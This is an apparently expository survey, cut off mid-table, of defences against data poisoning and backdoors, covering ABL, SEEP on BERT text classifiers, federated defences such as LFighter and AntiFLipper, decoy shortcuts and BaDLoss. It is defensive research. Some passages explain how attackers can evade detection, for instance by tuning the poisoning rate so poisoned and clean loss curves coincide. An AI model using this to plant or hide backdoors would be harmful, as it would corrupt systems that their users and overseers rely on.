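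$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X), \qquad H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y) \log p(y)$$

Here $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about $Y$, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once $X$ is known. If the variables are independent, their mutual information is zero. In one of the paper's checks, a tenth of the training images carry a trigger, so the uncertainty about whether a random image has one is $-0.1 \log 0.1 - 0.9 \log 0.9 = 0.325$ nats (a nat is the unit of information when the logarithm is natural). Only images with the target label can have a trigger, and about half of them do, so the uncertainty remains for those images but not for the rest. On average, knowing the label reduces the uncertainty by 0.194 nats, which is the mutual information between label and trigger.

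The poisoning in this example was heavy. For most attacks, Liu and colleagues added the trigger to 10% of the images in every class, including the target class, and gave those images the target label. In CIFAR-10, that label then covers 5,000 poisoned and 4,500 clean images, a class share of 53%. In their lighter setting, with 1% of the images poisoned, the class share is about 9%.

Liu and colleagues tracked two quantities for each class. Input information, $I(X;T)$, is the mutual information between the image $X$ and the activations $T$ of the network's last hidden layer. It is high if different images produce distinguishable activations and low if the network maps them all to nearly the same point. Output information, $I(T;Y_{\text{pred}})$, is the mutual information between those activations and the predicted probabilities, and they interpret it as a measure of the network's confidence.

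In an ordinary network, which has no randomness, the input information always equals the logarithm of the number of images, whatever the network has learned. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the activations, including during training. They then estimated each value by training a separate small network for up to 350 epochs. Repeating that for every class at every chosen epoch takes far more computation than saving a loss that the training program has already computed.

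The main experiments tested six attacks on ResNet-18, a common image network, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. BadNets stamps a visible patch on the image, Blend mixes a faint pattern into all of it, and Adap-Blend is a variant of Blend designed to be harder to detect. WaNet warps the image slightly, and FTrojan hides its trigger in the image's frequencies. Label-Consistent (LC) is a clean-label attack, run with 25% of the target class's images altered in the heavier setting and 10% in the lighter one. Adap-Blend and FTrojan appear only in the heavier CIFAR-10 setting.

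With heavy poisoning, the result depended on the attack. Under BadNets, the target class had higher input information than the clean classes throughout training, entirely because of its poisoned images. Under LC, the target class had higher input information early in training. Under Blend, the target class ended up indistinguishable from the clean classes, even though the input information of its poisoned images had fallen almost to zero. The patterns on SVHN were similar.

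Liu and colleagues attribute the BadNets result to the network having to encode both the trigger and the original content of each poisoned image. A simpler explanation may be the variety of the poisoned images, which come from all ten classes and so differ more than the images of any one class. Relabelling them without a trigger might therefore raise the input information too.

With light poisoning, the target class's input information converged to values nearly indistinguishable from those of the clean classes under all four attacks tested. This is roughly what the dilution argument predicts, although mutual information is not a plain average. Let $q$ be the class share and $B$ indicate whether an image has the trigger. Since the image determines $B$, the input information of the class splits into

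$$I_{\text{class}} = (1-q)\,I_{\text{clean}} + q\,I_{\text{poisoned}} + I(B;T)$$

The last term measures how well the activations reveal which images have the trigger. It can't exceed the uncertainty about $B$, which is 0.69 nats for a class share of 53% and 0.31 nats for 9%. In the lighter setting, the input information of the Blend and WaNet images fell to near zero. The weighted average is then about 9% below the clean value, and the last term offsets some or all of that difference.

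In the heavier setting, dilution alone should have put the Blend class far below the others, because 53% of its images were near zero. The last term, $I(B;T)$, can explain why it wasn't. Blend's poisoned images formed a separate cluster, so this term was probably close to its maximum of 0.69 nats, which would close the gap if the clean classes had about 1.3 nats or less. A class-level signal can therefore fail even when more than half the class is poisoned, if the two effects cancel.

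Liu and colleagues also summarize their curves with a "stealth score", the average deviation of the target class from the clean classes at selected epochs. A lower score means a stealthier attack.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, heavy | CIFAR-10, light | SVHN, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| WaNet | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Blend | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Adap-Blend | 0.47 | – | – |
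| LC | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| FTrojan | 0.55 | – | – |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that BadNets, the most visible attack, is generally the stealthiest or close to it. Their score averages the deviations of the target class's clean images, its poisoned images, and the class as a whole. A defender can compute only the whole-class deviation, which stood out for BadNets but not for Blend, so BadNets isn't necessarily the hardest attack for a defender to detect. Because the score includes the other two groups, most scores rise in the lighter setting even though the class as a whole becomes harder to tell apart. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring mutual information during training but report no detection or false positive rates.

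### Two clusters inside each class

An older method found the target class at a class share of 9%. In *Poison as a Cure*, Chan and Ong (2019) planted backdoors in CIFAR-10. They added a trigger to 500 images from one source class and gave them the target label, so the class share was 500 out of 5,500. The trigger was either a second image overlaid at 20% opacity or a single recoloured pixel. They tried each trigger on nine pairs of classes, for a total of 18 experiments.

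Their signal is the input gradient, the derivative of a sample's loss with respect to each pixel. They argue that a backdoored network develops large weights that respond only to the trigger, so poisoned images should have large gradients where the trigger sits. In a single image, noise hides this pattern. To recover it, they model the input gradient of an image in the target class as

$$z = \theta\mu + g$$

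where $\mu$ is the trigger's pattern, $g$ is random noise of variance $\eta$ in every pixel, and $\theta$ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the class is poisoned, then

$$\mathbb{E}[zz^\top] = \varepsilon\,\mu\mu^\top + \eta I$$

The noise contributes equally in all directions, so the gradients vary most in the direction of $\mu$. This direction is the matrix's eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, so the defender can compute it without knowing the trigger or which images are poisoned.

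Chan and Ong then reduce each image to one number, the component of its gradient along that direction, and fit two clusters to these numbers in every class. Because the fitting always returns two clusters, the useful signal is the distance between them. In a clean class the clusters nearly coincide, whereas in the target class one contains mostly clean images and the other mostly poisoned ones. In all 18 experiments, the target class had the largest distance between its clusters.

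The method also identifies the source class. Chan and Ong recomputed the gradients of the suspect images with each possible class as the label in the loss, and the true source class gave the strongest signal every time. With both classes known, the method detected 84% to 100% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged at most 3.2% of the clean images in the target class. On the same data, activation clustering, which splits a class by the network's internal activations, detected 6% to 97% of the poisoned images and, in the worst case, flagged half of the clean ones.

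The contrast with the lighter setting of Liu and colleagues suggests that when poison makes up 9% of a class, averaging over the class can hide poison that a comparison within the class would reveal. But the two experiments also differ in the signal, the triggers and the number of source classes, among other things. All 18 of Chan and Ong's datasets were poisoned, so picking the class with the largest distance could never raise a false alarm. Chan and Ong suggest a threshold based on the average distance in the other classes, but the 18 experiments don't show how often it would flag a clean dataset. They computed the gradients only once, after training, but a defender could do the same with weights saved during the run.

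### Federated training

In federated learning, the server that combines the participants' work receives only the weights each participant returns after training on private data. It has no access to the samples or their labels, so it can't group losses by class. It can compute each participant's overall gradient by subtracting the returned weights from the weights it sent out and dividing by the learning rate.

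Jebreel and colleagues measured how visible a label flip is in the output layer. One participant trained an 11-million-weight network twice from the same starting point, once with correct labels and once with all its cats labelled as dogs. The angle between the two complete updates was only 0.41 degrees, and their lengths were almost identical. In the weights leading to the "cat" and "dog" output neurons, the angle was 115 degrees, and the poisoned gradient was nearly three times as long as the honest one. This difference comes from the output-layer errors described earlier, and it is hard to see in the complete update because that includes millions of unrelated weights.

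Their defence, LFighter, makes use of this in every round:

1. For each output neuron, the server adds up the gradient lengths over all participants. It takes the two neurons with the largest sums as the suspected source and target classes.
2. It sorts the participants into two clusters by their gradients at those two neurons.
3. It scores each cluster by multiplying its share of the participants by how widely its gradients spread in direction. It discards the cluster with the lower score, on the assumption that attackers are fewer and more alike than honest participants.

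If every participant holds only one class, the server instead chooses the number of clusters from the data. It then looks for two clusters with the same dominant neuron and drops the smaller one. Jebreel and colleagues tested LFighter on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and film reviews, with up to half of the participants attacking. They report that it stayed robust in every test and that, when participants held equal mixes of CIFAR-10 classes, it excluded every attacker even when half were attackers.

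These results are weak evidence of how well LFighter identifies the affected classes. The CIFAR-10 attack relabeled dogs as cats, which networks confuse anyway. In Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer's similar setup, the model classified 15.6% of dogs as cats without any attack. The neurons for those two classes might therefore have had the largest gradients even in a clean run. The attack on digits relabeled sevens as ones, which also look alike. A flip between dissimilar classes, such as trucks to birds, would have been a better test.

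LFighter also has no way to indicate that there is no attack. Two neurons always have the largest gradients, and unless each participant holds a single class, the server always discards one of the two clusters. It therefore excludes honest participants in every round even when there are no attackers. This seems to do little harm when participants' data are similar, but it means that an exclusion is not evidence of an attack.

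FL-Defender compares participants' last-layer gradients without having to choose two neurons. The server computes the cosine similarity between each participant's gradient and every other participant's, and compresses these similarities to two numbers per participant. It then scores each participant by how well they agree with the median, and adds up the scores over the rounds. With four attackers among 20 participants, FL-Defender raised accuracy on dogs from 44.0% to 65.1% when all participants had the same mix of classes. When their mixes differed, accuracy rose from 44.2% to 58.1%, compared with about 66% when nobody attacked. Against backdoors on CIFAR-10 with different mixes, FL-Defender and all the methods it was compared with did poorly. FL-Defender also gives zero weight to participants who score below the first quartile, so it ignores about a quarter of them even if all are honest.

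Different mixes are a problem because even honest participants then send different gradients. *AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses accuracy instead of gradients to assess participants. Each participant measures how accurately the current shared model predicts the participant's own labels and reports that single number. The server lowers its trust in participants who report below-average accuracy and excludes a participant after six rounds of very low trust.

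In the AntiFLipper experiments, 8 of 20 participants were attackers, and each participant's class proportions were drawn at random, which produced moderate differences between participants. On CIFAR-10, the server identified all eight attackers by round 18 and excluded no honest participant. AntiFLipper's accuracy averaged over all rounds was 68.2%, compared with 64.6% for LFighter and 51.0% for plain averaging. With equal class proportions, AntiFLipper and LFighter were almost level, at 70.1% and 70.0%.

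The gap under different mixes is not good evidence against LFighter's handling of targeted attacks. The attackers in Rahman and colleagues' tests swapped all ten labels in pairs, which affects every output neuron, while LFighter examines two. Such an attack isn't targeted and leaves no single affected class to find, and AntiFLipper wouldn't identify one even if it existed.

Swapping all the labels also makes the attackers easy to spot by accuracy, because the model's predictions match almost none of their labels. An attacker who relabels only dogs as cats would be much harder to spot. Based on the clean-model figures in *FL-Defender*, the model's predictions match 63.6% of dog labels when the labels are correct and 15.6% when they are changed to "cat". If dogs are a tenth of the attacker's data, this lowers the reported accuracy by about 4.8 points. An honest participant who holds only dogs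 would report an accuracy 13 points below the overall 77%. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that the method may exclude honest participants whose data differ persistently from the rest, and they did not test stronger differences in the data.

AntiFLipper also depends on participants being unable to falsify the accuracy they report. The tests of LFighter, FL-Defender and AntiFLipper used attackers who alter their data and then train as instructed. A malicious participant could instead edit the update directly. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of over 32 attacks and defences in federated learning, notes that researchers often evaluate defences against altered data and against altered updates separately.

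## Finding samples that are learned unusually fast

A wrong label usually raises a sample's loss, but a backdoor sample also contains a trigger that predicts its wrong label. If the network learns the trigger before it learns what a car or a deer looks like, the sample's loss falls while the loss on most clean samples is still high. A defender can look for poison among the samples with the lowest loss early in training. This works against the most familiar backdoors, but some effective attacks use samples that the network learns more slowly than clean data.

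### Why a network can learn a trigger first

The output-layer gradient $\delta_k h$ gives a rough estimate of how fast a network picks up a feature. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of the training samples have the feature ($h = 1$), the rest lack it ($h = 0$), and a fraction $\pi$ of those that have it carry label $t$. Let $p$ be the average probability that the network gives to $t$ on samples with the feature. The error at neuron $t$ then averages $p - \pi$ over those samples, and each training step raises the weight from the feature to the neuron in proportion to

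$$r(\pi - p)$$

The weight grows quickly if the feature is common and nearly always comes with the same label. It stops growing once $p$ reaches $\pi$, at which point a sample labelled $t$ has a loss of about $-\log \pi$. The table applies this to CIFAR-10, where $p$ starts at about 0.1. The partial backdoor includes cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These teach the network to respond to the trigger only on the source class.

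| Feature | $r$ | $\pi$ | Initial push | Loss from this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger on 5,000 images, universal | 10% | 1 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Trigger on 500 images, universal | 1% | 1 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Trigger on 25 images, universal | 0.05% | 1 | 0.0005 | 0 |
| Trigger on 500 relabelled airplanes and 1,000 cover images, partial | 3% | 0.41 | 0.009 | 0.9 |
| Truck shape, 500 of 5,000 trucks relabelled as cars | 10% | 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |

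Ordinary features rarely indicate one class as clearly as a universal trigger does. Wheels, for instance, appear on both cars and trucks. The estimate doesn't account for how strongly a trigger shows in the image or how long the earlier layers need to form a feature. The second factor probably makes simple triggers faster to learn, because a white square is almost directly visible in the pixels, while detecting a wheel takes several layers.

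### Anti-Backdoor Learning

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Li, Koren and colleagues measured this effect and used it to build a defence. For each of nine backdoor attacks, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, trained a small image network on it, and compared the mean loss of the poisoned and clean samples. The loss on poisoned samples fell faster for all nine attacks, and for six of them it was almost zero after two epochs. For BadNets, the visible-patch attack, it fell faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5% or 1%, as we would expect from the factor $r$.

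Li and colleagues argue that attackers can't avoid this fast learning. If the network learned a trigger slowly, the attack would succeed less often or need more poisoned samples, so the strongest attacks should be the easiest to detect.

They also explain why a defender can't simply discard the samples with the lowest loss. Some poisoned samples still have a high loss in the early epochs, and the strongest attacks work with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, so missing a few can be enough for the attack to succeed. After about 20 epochs many clean samples have a low loss too. Their method, known as ABL, therefore changes the training itself:

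1. For the first 20 epochs, the training program replaces the loss $\ell$ with $\text{sign}(\ell - \gamma)\cdot\ell$, where $\gamma = 0.5$. Above 0.5, training proceeds as usual. Below 0.5, which corresponds to a label probability above 61%, the sign flips and the next step pushes the loss back up.
2. The program sets aside the 1% of samples with the lowest loss, 500 images in CIFAR-10.
3. It trains for another 60 epochs on all the data to recover accuracy.
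4. In the last 20 epochs, at a very low learning rate, it minimises the mean loss on the other 99% minus the mean loss on the isolated 1%. This raises the loss on the isolated samples, so the network unlearns the link between trigger and label.

The first step should keep the loss of clean samples near 0.5 while the loss of poisoned samples drops well below it. But the formula also pushes the poisoned samples' loss back up, and Li and colleagues say only that this loss falls fast enough to escape the push. This is easier to understand if the program takes the sign from the mean loss of a whole batch. Clean samples dominate that mean, so it can stay near 0.5 while the loss of the few poisoned samples falls much lower. The "flooding" loss $|\ell - b| + b$, an existing remedy for overfitting, worked about as well in their tests, which is unsurprising because it has the same gradient.

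With BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate, on each of three datasets, all the isolated samples were poisoned. Without the change to the loss, precision after 20 epochs was 26% on CIFAR-10, 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. Picking samples at random would give 10%. A defender who only recorded the loss and ranked the CIFAR-10 samples at epoch 20 would therefore have learned little, even about this simple attack. A ranking at epoch 2 might do better, but Li and colleagues don't report its precision.

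The 500 isolated images included at most a tenth of the 5,000 poisoned ones, so the detection rate was low despite the high precision. When Li and colleagues discarded those 500 images and retrained from scratch, the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. Isolating 20% of the data before retraining lowered the success rate to 11.2%.

Unlearning can work with so few samples because the loss in the last step averages the isolated images separately from the rest. The 4,500 poisoned images that remain among the other 49,500 make up 9.1% of that group's mean, while the isolated images make up all of theirs. If individual poisoned images have gradients of about equal size, the push away from the target class is 11 times the pull towards it. The ratio falls to about 2 when half the data is poisoned and 1.4 at 70%. This roughly matches the stress tests, in which ABL kept the success rate of four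 attacks below 28% at a poisoning rate of 50%, but left Blend at 62.3% and Dynamic at 69.4% at a rate of 70%.

These were the final attack success rates on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 10%:

| Attack | How it works | Success after ABL |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | visible patch | 3.0% |
| Trojan | watermark computed from a trained network | 3.8% |
| Blend | pattern mixed into the whole image | 16.2% |
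| Dynamic | different trigger for each image | 18.5% |
| SIG | faint stripes, clean-label | 0.1% |
| Label-Consistent | patch and noise, clean-label | 0.0% |
| Feature collision | altered internal representation | 0.1% |
| DFST | change of image style | 5.3% |
| Latent backdoor | optimised trigger | 0.1% |
| Composite | mixture of existing features | 29.8% |

With ABL, the attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time on average, compared with 97.7% without a defence. The average was 7.3% over five attacks on GTSRB and 6.0% over four attacks on the ImageNet subset. Li and colleagues suspect that Blend does comparatively well because its pattern merges with the background and resembles patterns in clean images. For the two clean-label attacks, a poisoning rate of 10% would mean altering every image in the target class, which few attackers could do. At a rate of 1%, ABL also reduced the success rates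 of both attacks to practically zero, although they were only 62.1% and 54.4% without a defence.

ABL models were slightly more accurate on clean images than the undefended backdoored models (84.8% against 83.6%). This comparison favours ABL, because its 60-epoch recovery stage used augmentation and the undefended models trained without any. On an unpoisoned dataset, accuracy was 88.4% with ABL and 89.1% with ordinary training.

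### Spreading suspicion from a few seeds

ABL isolates a small number of the poisoned samples and then makes the network unlearn the trigger. *SEEP* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) also starts from a small set of suspects, but uses them to find the rest of the poisoned samples so that the defender can remove all of the poison. It works with text classifiers fine-tuned from the language model BERT for three epochs.

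Their score for a sample is its inverse confidence. If $p_i^{(e)}$ is again the probability of the label at epoch $e$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\frac{1}{1 - p_i^{(e)}}$$

Inverse confidence exaggerates differences between probabilities close to 1. A sample with a probability of 0.99 in all three epochs scores 100. One with probabilities of 0.5, 0.99 and 0.9999 scores about 3,370, although its mean probability is lower (0.83 compared with 0.99). The epoch in which the network was most certain dominates the score, and this will often be the last one. Inverse confidence therefore picks out samples on which the network becomes extremely certain, which may not be the ones it learned first.

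SEEP then proceeds as follows:

1. It takes the 1% of samples with the highest inverse confidence as seeds.
2. For each suspect, it finds the five nearest remaining samples in the network's last hidden layer and adds them to the suspects.
3. It repeats this until the newly added samples lie, on average, where the seeds are very sparse. To measure this, it estimates the density of the seeds and stops when the average density at the new samples falls below a fixed threshold.

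He et al. tested SEEP on film reviews (SST-2), tweets (OLID), news articles (AG News) and question-sentence pairs (QNLI), mostly with 20% of the training data poisoned. The four attacks inserted rare words, inserted a fixed sentence, paraphrased the text into an unusual sentence structure, or replaced words with synonyms. The synonym attack, called LWS, trains a separate model to choose the replacements, so no single word or phrase serves as the trigger.

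To check whether the second step was necessary, they discarded the same number of samples using training dynamics alone. The table shows the attack success rate after retraining:

| Dataset and attack | Training dynamics alone | SEEP |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, fixed sentence | 4.1% | 2.3% |
| Film reviews, synonyms | 95.6% | 29.4% |
| Question pairs, fixed sentence | 5.2% | 4.8% |
| Question pairs, synonyms | 48.8% | 15.6% |

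Training dynamics alone were nearly enough against the fixed-sentence attack. In the synonym attack, many poisoned samples don't stand out by their confidence, and He and colleagues suggest that this is because the network needs more training steps to link the synonym patterns with the target label. But these samples lie close together in the hidden layer, so a few correct seeds lead to most of the others. The remaining 29.4% overstates the attack's effect, because a model trained on clean data already gave the attacker's label to 22.4% of the altered reviews.

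This works only if nearly all the seeds are poisoned samples. When He and colleagues chose seeds by plain confidence instead, they included a few clean samples, and the search spread to those samples' clean neighbours. Under the synonym attack, the false positive rate rose from 5.7% to 46.3% on film reviews and from 0.5% to 87.9% on question pairs.

Averaged over the four attacks, SEEP with inverse confidence detected 97.6% to 99.7% of the poisoned samples, depending on the dataset. The average false positive rate was 0.4% on question pairs, 3.0% on film reviews, 5.9% on tweets and 13.4% on news. On news, these rates give a precision of about 65%, even with a fifth of the data poisoned. The hardest case was the synonym attack on film reviews, where SEEP missed 9.5% of the poisoned samples.

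SEEP always starts with seeds, so it flags at least 1% of a clean dataset. In these tests, this lowered accuracy by at most half a percentage point. A lower poisoning rate makes pure seeds harder to find, but when He and colleagues poisoned only 1% of the film reviews with synonyms, SEEP still reduced the attack's success rate from 83.9% to 26.3%.

### A decoy shortcut

A defender can also add a branch to the network where the trigger is easier to learn. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a two-layer branch that connects the image to the classifier, parallel to the main network, and trained both together on poisoned CIFAR-10 data. In the early epochs, under five attacks, the short branch had a higher attack success rate and a lower accuracy on clean images than the main network. This is more direct evidence for the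 simplicity argument than a loss curve, because both branches are trained on the same samples at the same time.

The main network also learned the backdoor. When Zhu and colleagues used the shortcut without further constraints and removed it after training, the five attacks still succeeded 90.8% of the time on average. Their defence, Trapping and Removing (TR), therefore adds constraints to keep the branches apart.

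For each sample, TR combines the two branches' predictions and gives more weight to the less certain branch. If $E_o$ and $E_h$ are the entropies of the predictions from the main network and the shortcut, the main network's weight is

$$w_o = \frac{E_o}{E_o + E_h}$$

The shortcut learns some easy clean images early. Once it predicts them with high confidence, this rule gives the main network most of the weight so that it can learn them too. The rule would also let the main network learn the poisoned images, so after the first epoch TR adds four terms to the loss. They reward the branches for having different internal representations and different predictions, push each branch away from what the other learned in the previous epoch, and keep the shortcut close to its own earlier representation. After training, the defender removes the shortcut.

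With all four terms, the attack success rate was 0% for BadNets and SIG, 0.01% for Blend, 1.06% for Dynamic and 1.33% for WaNet. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 88.9% and 90.0%. Removing any one term raised the success rate above 80% for WaNet and above 65% for Dynamic. These two attacks have complex triggers that the shortcut takes longer to learn, so the main network has time to learn them first.

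TR produces a model rather than a list of suspected samples, so it has no detection rate. A defender could probably compile such a list for inspection from the samples whose label the shortcut predicts, because by the end of training the shortcut assigned the target class to every triggered image but classified only about 10% of clean images correctly.

The method also loses little accuracy when there is no poison. On clean CIFAR-10, TR reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for ordinary training. When Zhu and colleagues ran ABL on the same data, it reached 70.4%, well below the 88.4% that Li and colleagues reported. Zhu and colleagues attribute such losses to always treating part of the data as poisoned. The two ABL results differ too much for that to be the whole explanation, so differences in the training setup may also matter.

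### Measured loss curves

Li and colleagues expected models to learn every strong attack quickly. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* by comparing the losses of poisoned and clean CIFAR-10 samples under three attacks. They then designed Telltale, a detector that uses the whole loss trajectory.

With a white square as a universal trigger, the poisoned loss was always lower. With the same square as a partial trigger, the two curves overlapped and the poisoned loss was often higher. This fits the estimate above, because a partial trigger alone doesn't determine the label. In Gao and colleagues' detection experiment, 1% of the data were airplanes with the trigger, relabelled as automobiles, and another 2% were cover images from other classes. A network that relied on the square alone would give the poisoned airplanes a probability of only about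 0.41 for "automobile". To do better, it has to combine the square with the appearance of an airplane, so it first needs to learn what airplanes look like.

The third attack, Narcissus, contradicts the claim that strong attacks are always learned fast. It is a clean-label attack with an optimised trigger, and Gao and colleagues used it on 25 images, 0.05% of the training set. The loss on poisoned images stayed above the loss on clean images throughout 400 epochs, yet the attack succeeded 98.0% of the time. The trigger's rarity may partly explain the slow learning, since its initial push in the table is 200 times smaller than that of a trigger on 10% of the data. Zhu and colleagues report that TR defeats Narcissus, but their default poisoning rate is 10%, so their result is weak evidence that TR would defeat the 25-image version.

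Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, tested a wider set of seven attacks on CIFAR-10. They compared each attack's average loss trajectory over 50 epochs with the clean average. Again, the network learned some attacks faster than clean data and others more slowly, so their detector, BaDLoss, looks for unusual trajectories in either direction.

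They also found that the poisoning rate can affect whether poisoned samples are learned faster or slower than clean ones. When they blended random noise into the images, the poisoned samples were much harder to learn at a low rate but easier at a high enough one. At some rate in between, the two loss curves should roughly coincide, and Alex and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could choose the rate and the trigger to achieve this. The attack would then evade both rules that flag low losses and rules that flag high ones.

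ABL did badly in their single-attack tests on CIFAR-10, where the average attack success rate was 81.3% with ABL and 79.2% with no defence. They ran ABL and the five other existing defences with default settings, so better tuning might have helped. Their poisoning rates were also low, about 8% in total when all seven attacks were present at once. Many of the attacks would therefore have poisoned less than 1% of the training images. Since ABL isolates 1%, the isolated set would have to include clean images.

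Unlike samples with a universal backdoor, samples with flipped labels and no trigger are learned slowly. Swayamdipta and colleagues found that samples with untargeted flips had low confidence, and Toneva and colleagues found that such samples were often forgotten. Flips from a single source class should also keep a high loss until the network memorises them, as long as they are a minority of that class. If some trucks were relabelled as cars, a defender who discarded the lowest-loss samples labelled "car" would remove the most typical cars and keep the trucks.

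### Where a low-loss rule is justified

The evidence supports an early low-loss rule for universal dirty-label backdoors with a simple, fixed trigger, such as a patch in the corner of an image or a fixed sentence in a text. The trigger should be common enough to affect the early epochs. For a visible patch, a poisoning rate of 1% seems enough, since ABL reduced the success of BadNets from 99.5% to 3.0% at that rate. Patterns spread over the whole image may need a higher rate, as the noise-blending result suggests. The rule may also catch clean-label backdoors whose trigger covers a large part of the target class, like the SIG and Label-Consistent attacks that Li and colleagues tested. It should not be relied on for Narcissus or for partial backdoors.

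Even for these attacks, a defender can't tell from low losses alone whether a dataset is poisoned, because some samples always have the lowest losses. Grouping those samples by class can help. In a backdoor attack with one target class, every poisoned sample has the same label, so if ABL isolates only poisoned samples, all 500 images share that label. In a clean dataset, the easiest samples would normally come from several classes, though not in equal numbers. A defender can compare the label counts with those from an earlier clean run and inspect the images if one label has become much more common.

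## Finding samples by their full loss history

A low-loss rule uses each sample's loss at only one epoch, so it fails when clean and poisoned samples have similar losses at that epoch. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) reports that some overlap remains even after training. Most of the samples with the lowest loss are poisoned, but some clean samples have equally low losses, and no fixed threshold separates the two groups precisely.

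Which group has the higher loss can also change during training. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Alex and colleagues, samples poisoned with Narcissus had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss afterwards. A defender who ranked the samples by loss around epoch 10 would have seen nothing unusual, even though it is unusual for a sample's loss to start above that of clean samples and end below it. In the Narcissus run of Gao and colleagues, the poisoned loss never fell below the clean loss, perhaps because they used a smaller network and batches of 4 images instead of 128. So even a defender who knew the exact attack couldn't have known which epoch to check or whether to look for high or low losses.

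A trajectory of $E$ epochs is a point in $E$-dimensional space, and a threshold at one epoch uses only one of its coordinates. Suppose that at each epoch the clean losses scatter around their average with standard deviation $w$, and that the poisoned losses scatter equally around an average that lies $d$ higher or lower. For each sample, add up the squared distances from the clean average over all epochs. For clean samples, this sum has mean $Ew^2$ and, if the scatter is normal and independent between epochs, standard deviation $w^2\sqrt{2E}$. For poisoned samples the mean is $E(w^2 + d^2)$. Measured in clean standard deviations, the gap is

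$$\frac{E d^2}{w^2\sqrt{2E}} = \sqrt{\frac{E}{2}}\left(\frac{d}{w}\right)^2$$

With $d = w$, the gap is 0.7 for one epoch and 3.9 for 30. Squaring removes the sign of $d$, so the poisoned loss can be higher, lower, or switch between the two across epochs. A plain threshold at one epoch gives a gap of $d/w = 1$, but only if the defender guesses the direction correctly. The advantage of using 30 epochs shrinks quickly as $d$ gets smaller. With $d = w/2$, they give a gap of about 1. Real losses are also far from independent across epochs, because a difficult image tends to stay difficult, so 30 epochs provide much less information than 30 independent measurements.

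### Metadata Archaeology

The idea of comparing a sample's whole loss trajectory with those of reference samples comes from work on messy datasets. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) wanted to sort training samples into kinds, such as typical, atypical and mislabelled. They prepared 250 reference samples of each kind, mostly by simple transformations such as giving images random labels or adding noise to them. They then trained a network on the whole dataset, including the reference samples, and recorded every sample's loss trajectory.

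Siddiqui and colleagues classify an unknown sample by finding the 20 reference loss trajectories closest to that of the sample. If 14 of the 20 belong to images with random labels, the method assigns the sample a 70% probability of being mislabelled. On ImageNet, the network learned typical images fastest and images with random labels slowest, and the order of the groups stayed stable throughout training. Siddiqui and colleagues report that the method identified and corrected wrong labels about as well as much more complex methods. They did not test it on deliberate poisoning.

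The reference samples have to be part of the training set, because the loss on held-out samples diverges from the loss on training samples. The method also needs examples of every kind of sample it should recognise, and a defender can't prepare examples of an unknown trigger. BaDLoss, a detector by Alex and colleagues, therefore uses only clean reference samples and looks for samples whose loss trajectories are far from all the reference trajectories.

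### BaDLoss

The defender needs a probe set of 250 training samples known to be clean. BaDLoss then works as follows:

1. Train a network on the whole dataset for 30% of the epochs planned for the final model, which is 30 epochs for CIFAR-10. Record the loss of every sample at the end of each epoch.
2. Leave out any epoch whose mean loss is more than twice the average of the last three epochs kept. This removes sudden spikes, which occurred when several attacks were present at once.
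3. For every other sample, find the 50 probes with the nearest trajectories and compute a score from the distances.
4. Reject the 40% of samples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch on the rest.

If $s_i$ is the trajectory of sample $i$, and $N_i$ is the set of the 50 nearest probe trajectories, the score is

$$b_i = \sum_{g \in N_i} \ln\big(\lVert s_i - g\rVert_2 + \epsilon\big)$$

with $\epsilon = 10^{-8}$, so that the logarithm exists if the distance is zero. Alex and colleagues describe the score as proportional to the probability that the sample is poisoned, but a sum of logarithms can be negative, so it is better to use it only for ranking. Their pseudocode averages the plain distances instead. The logarithm gives close neighbours more influence: halving a distance lowers the score by 0.69, however small the distance already is.

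This invented example uses four epochs, three probes and the two nearest neighbours instead of 50. The probes' losses are (2.0, 1.2, 0.6, 0.3), (1.8, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2) and (2.1, 1.6, 1.0, 0.6).

| Sample | Losses at epochs 1 to 4 | Two nearest distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean but difficult | 2.4, 2.0, 1.5, 0.9 | 0.77, 1.40 | 0.08 |
| Poisoned, starts high and ends low | 2.8, 1.9, 0.5, 0.0 | 1.09, 1.11 | 0.19 |
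| Poisoned, learned fast | 1.5, 0.1, 0.0, 0.0 | 1.01, 1.38 | 0.33 |
| Poisoned, learned slowly | 2.6, 2.4, 2.1, 1.6 | 1.76, 2.40 | 1.44 |

At epoch 3, the sample that starts high and ends low has a loss of 0.5, the same as one of the probes, so no threshold at that epoch would single it out. Its score ranks it only narrowly above the clean sample, and a slightly more difficult clean image would have ranked above it. If the defender rejected the two highest-ranked of these four samples, this one would stay in the training set.

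Alex and colleagues tested BaDLoss on three image datasets: CIFAR-10, the GTSRB traffic signs, and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with about 9,500 training images. The table shows the attack success rate without a defence and after BaDLoss, with one attack present at a time. On CIFAR-10, most attacks poisoned about 1% of the images.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|
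| Patch in the corner | 92.9% → 1.0% | 90.4% → 0.3% | 71.8% → 29.2% |
| Single pixel | 67.1% → 0.9% | 1.0% → 0.0% | – |
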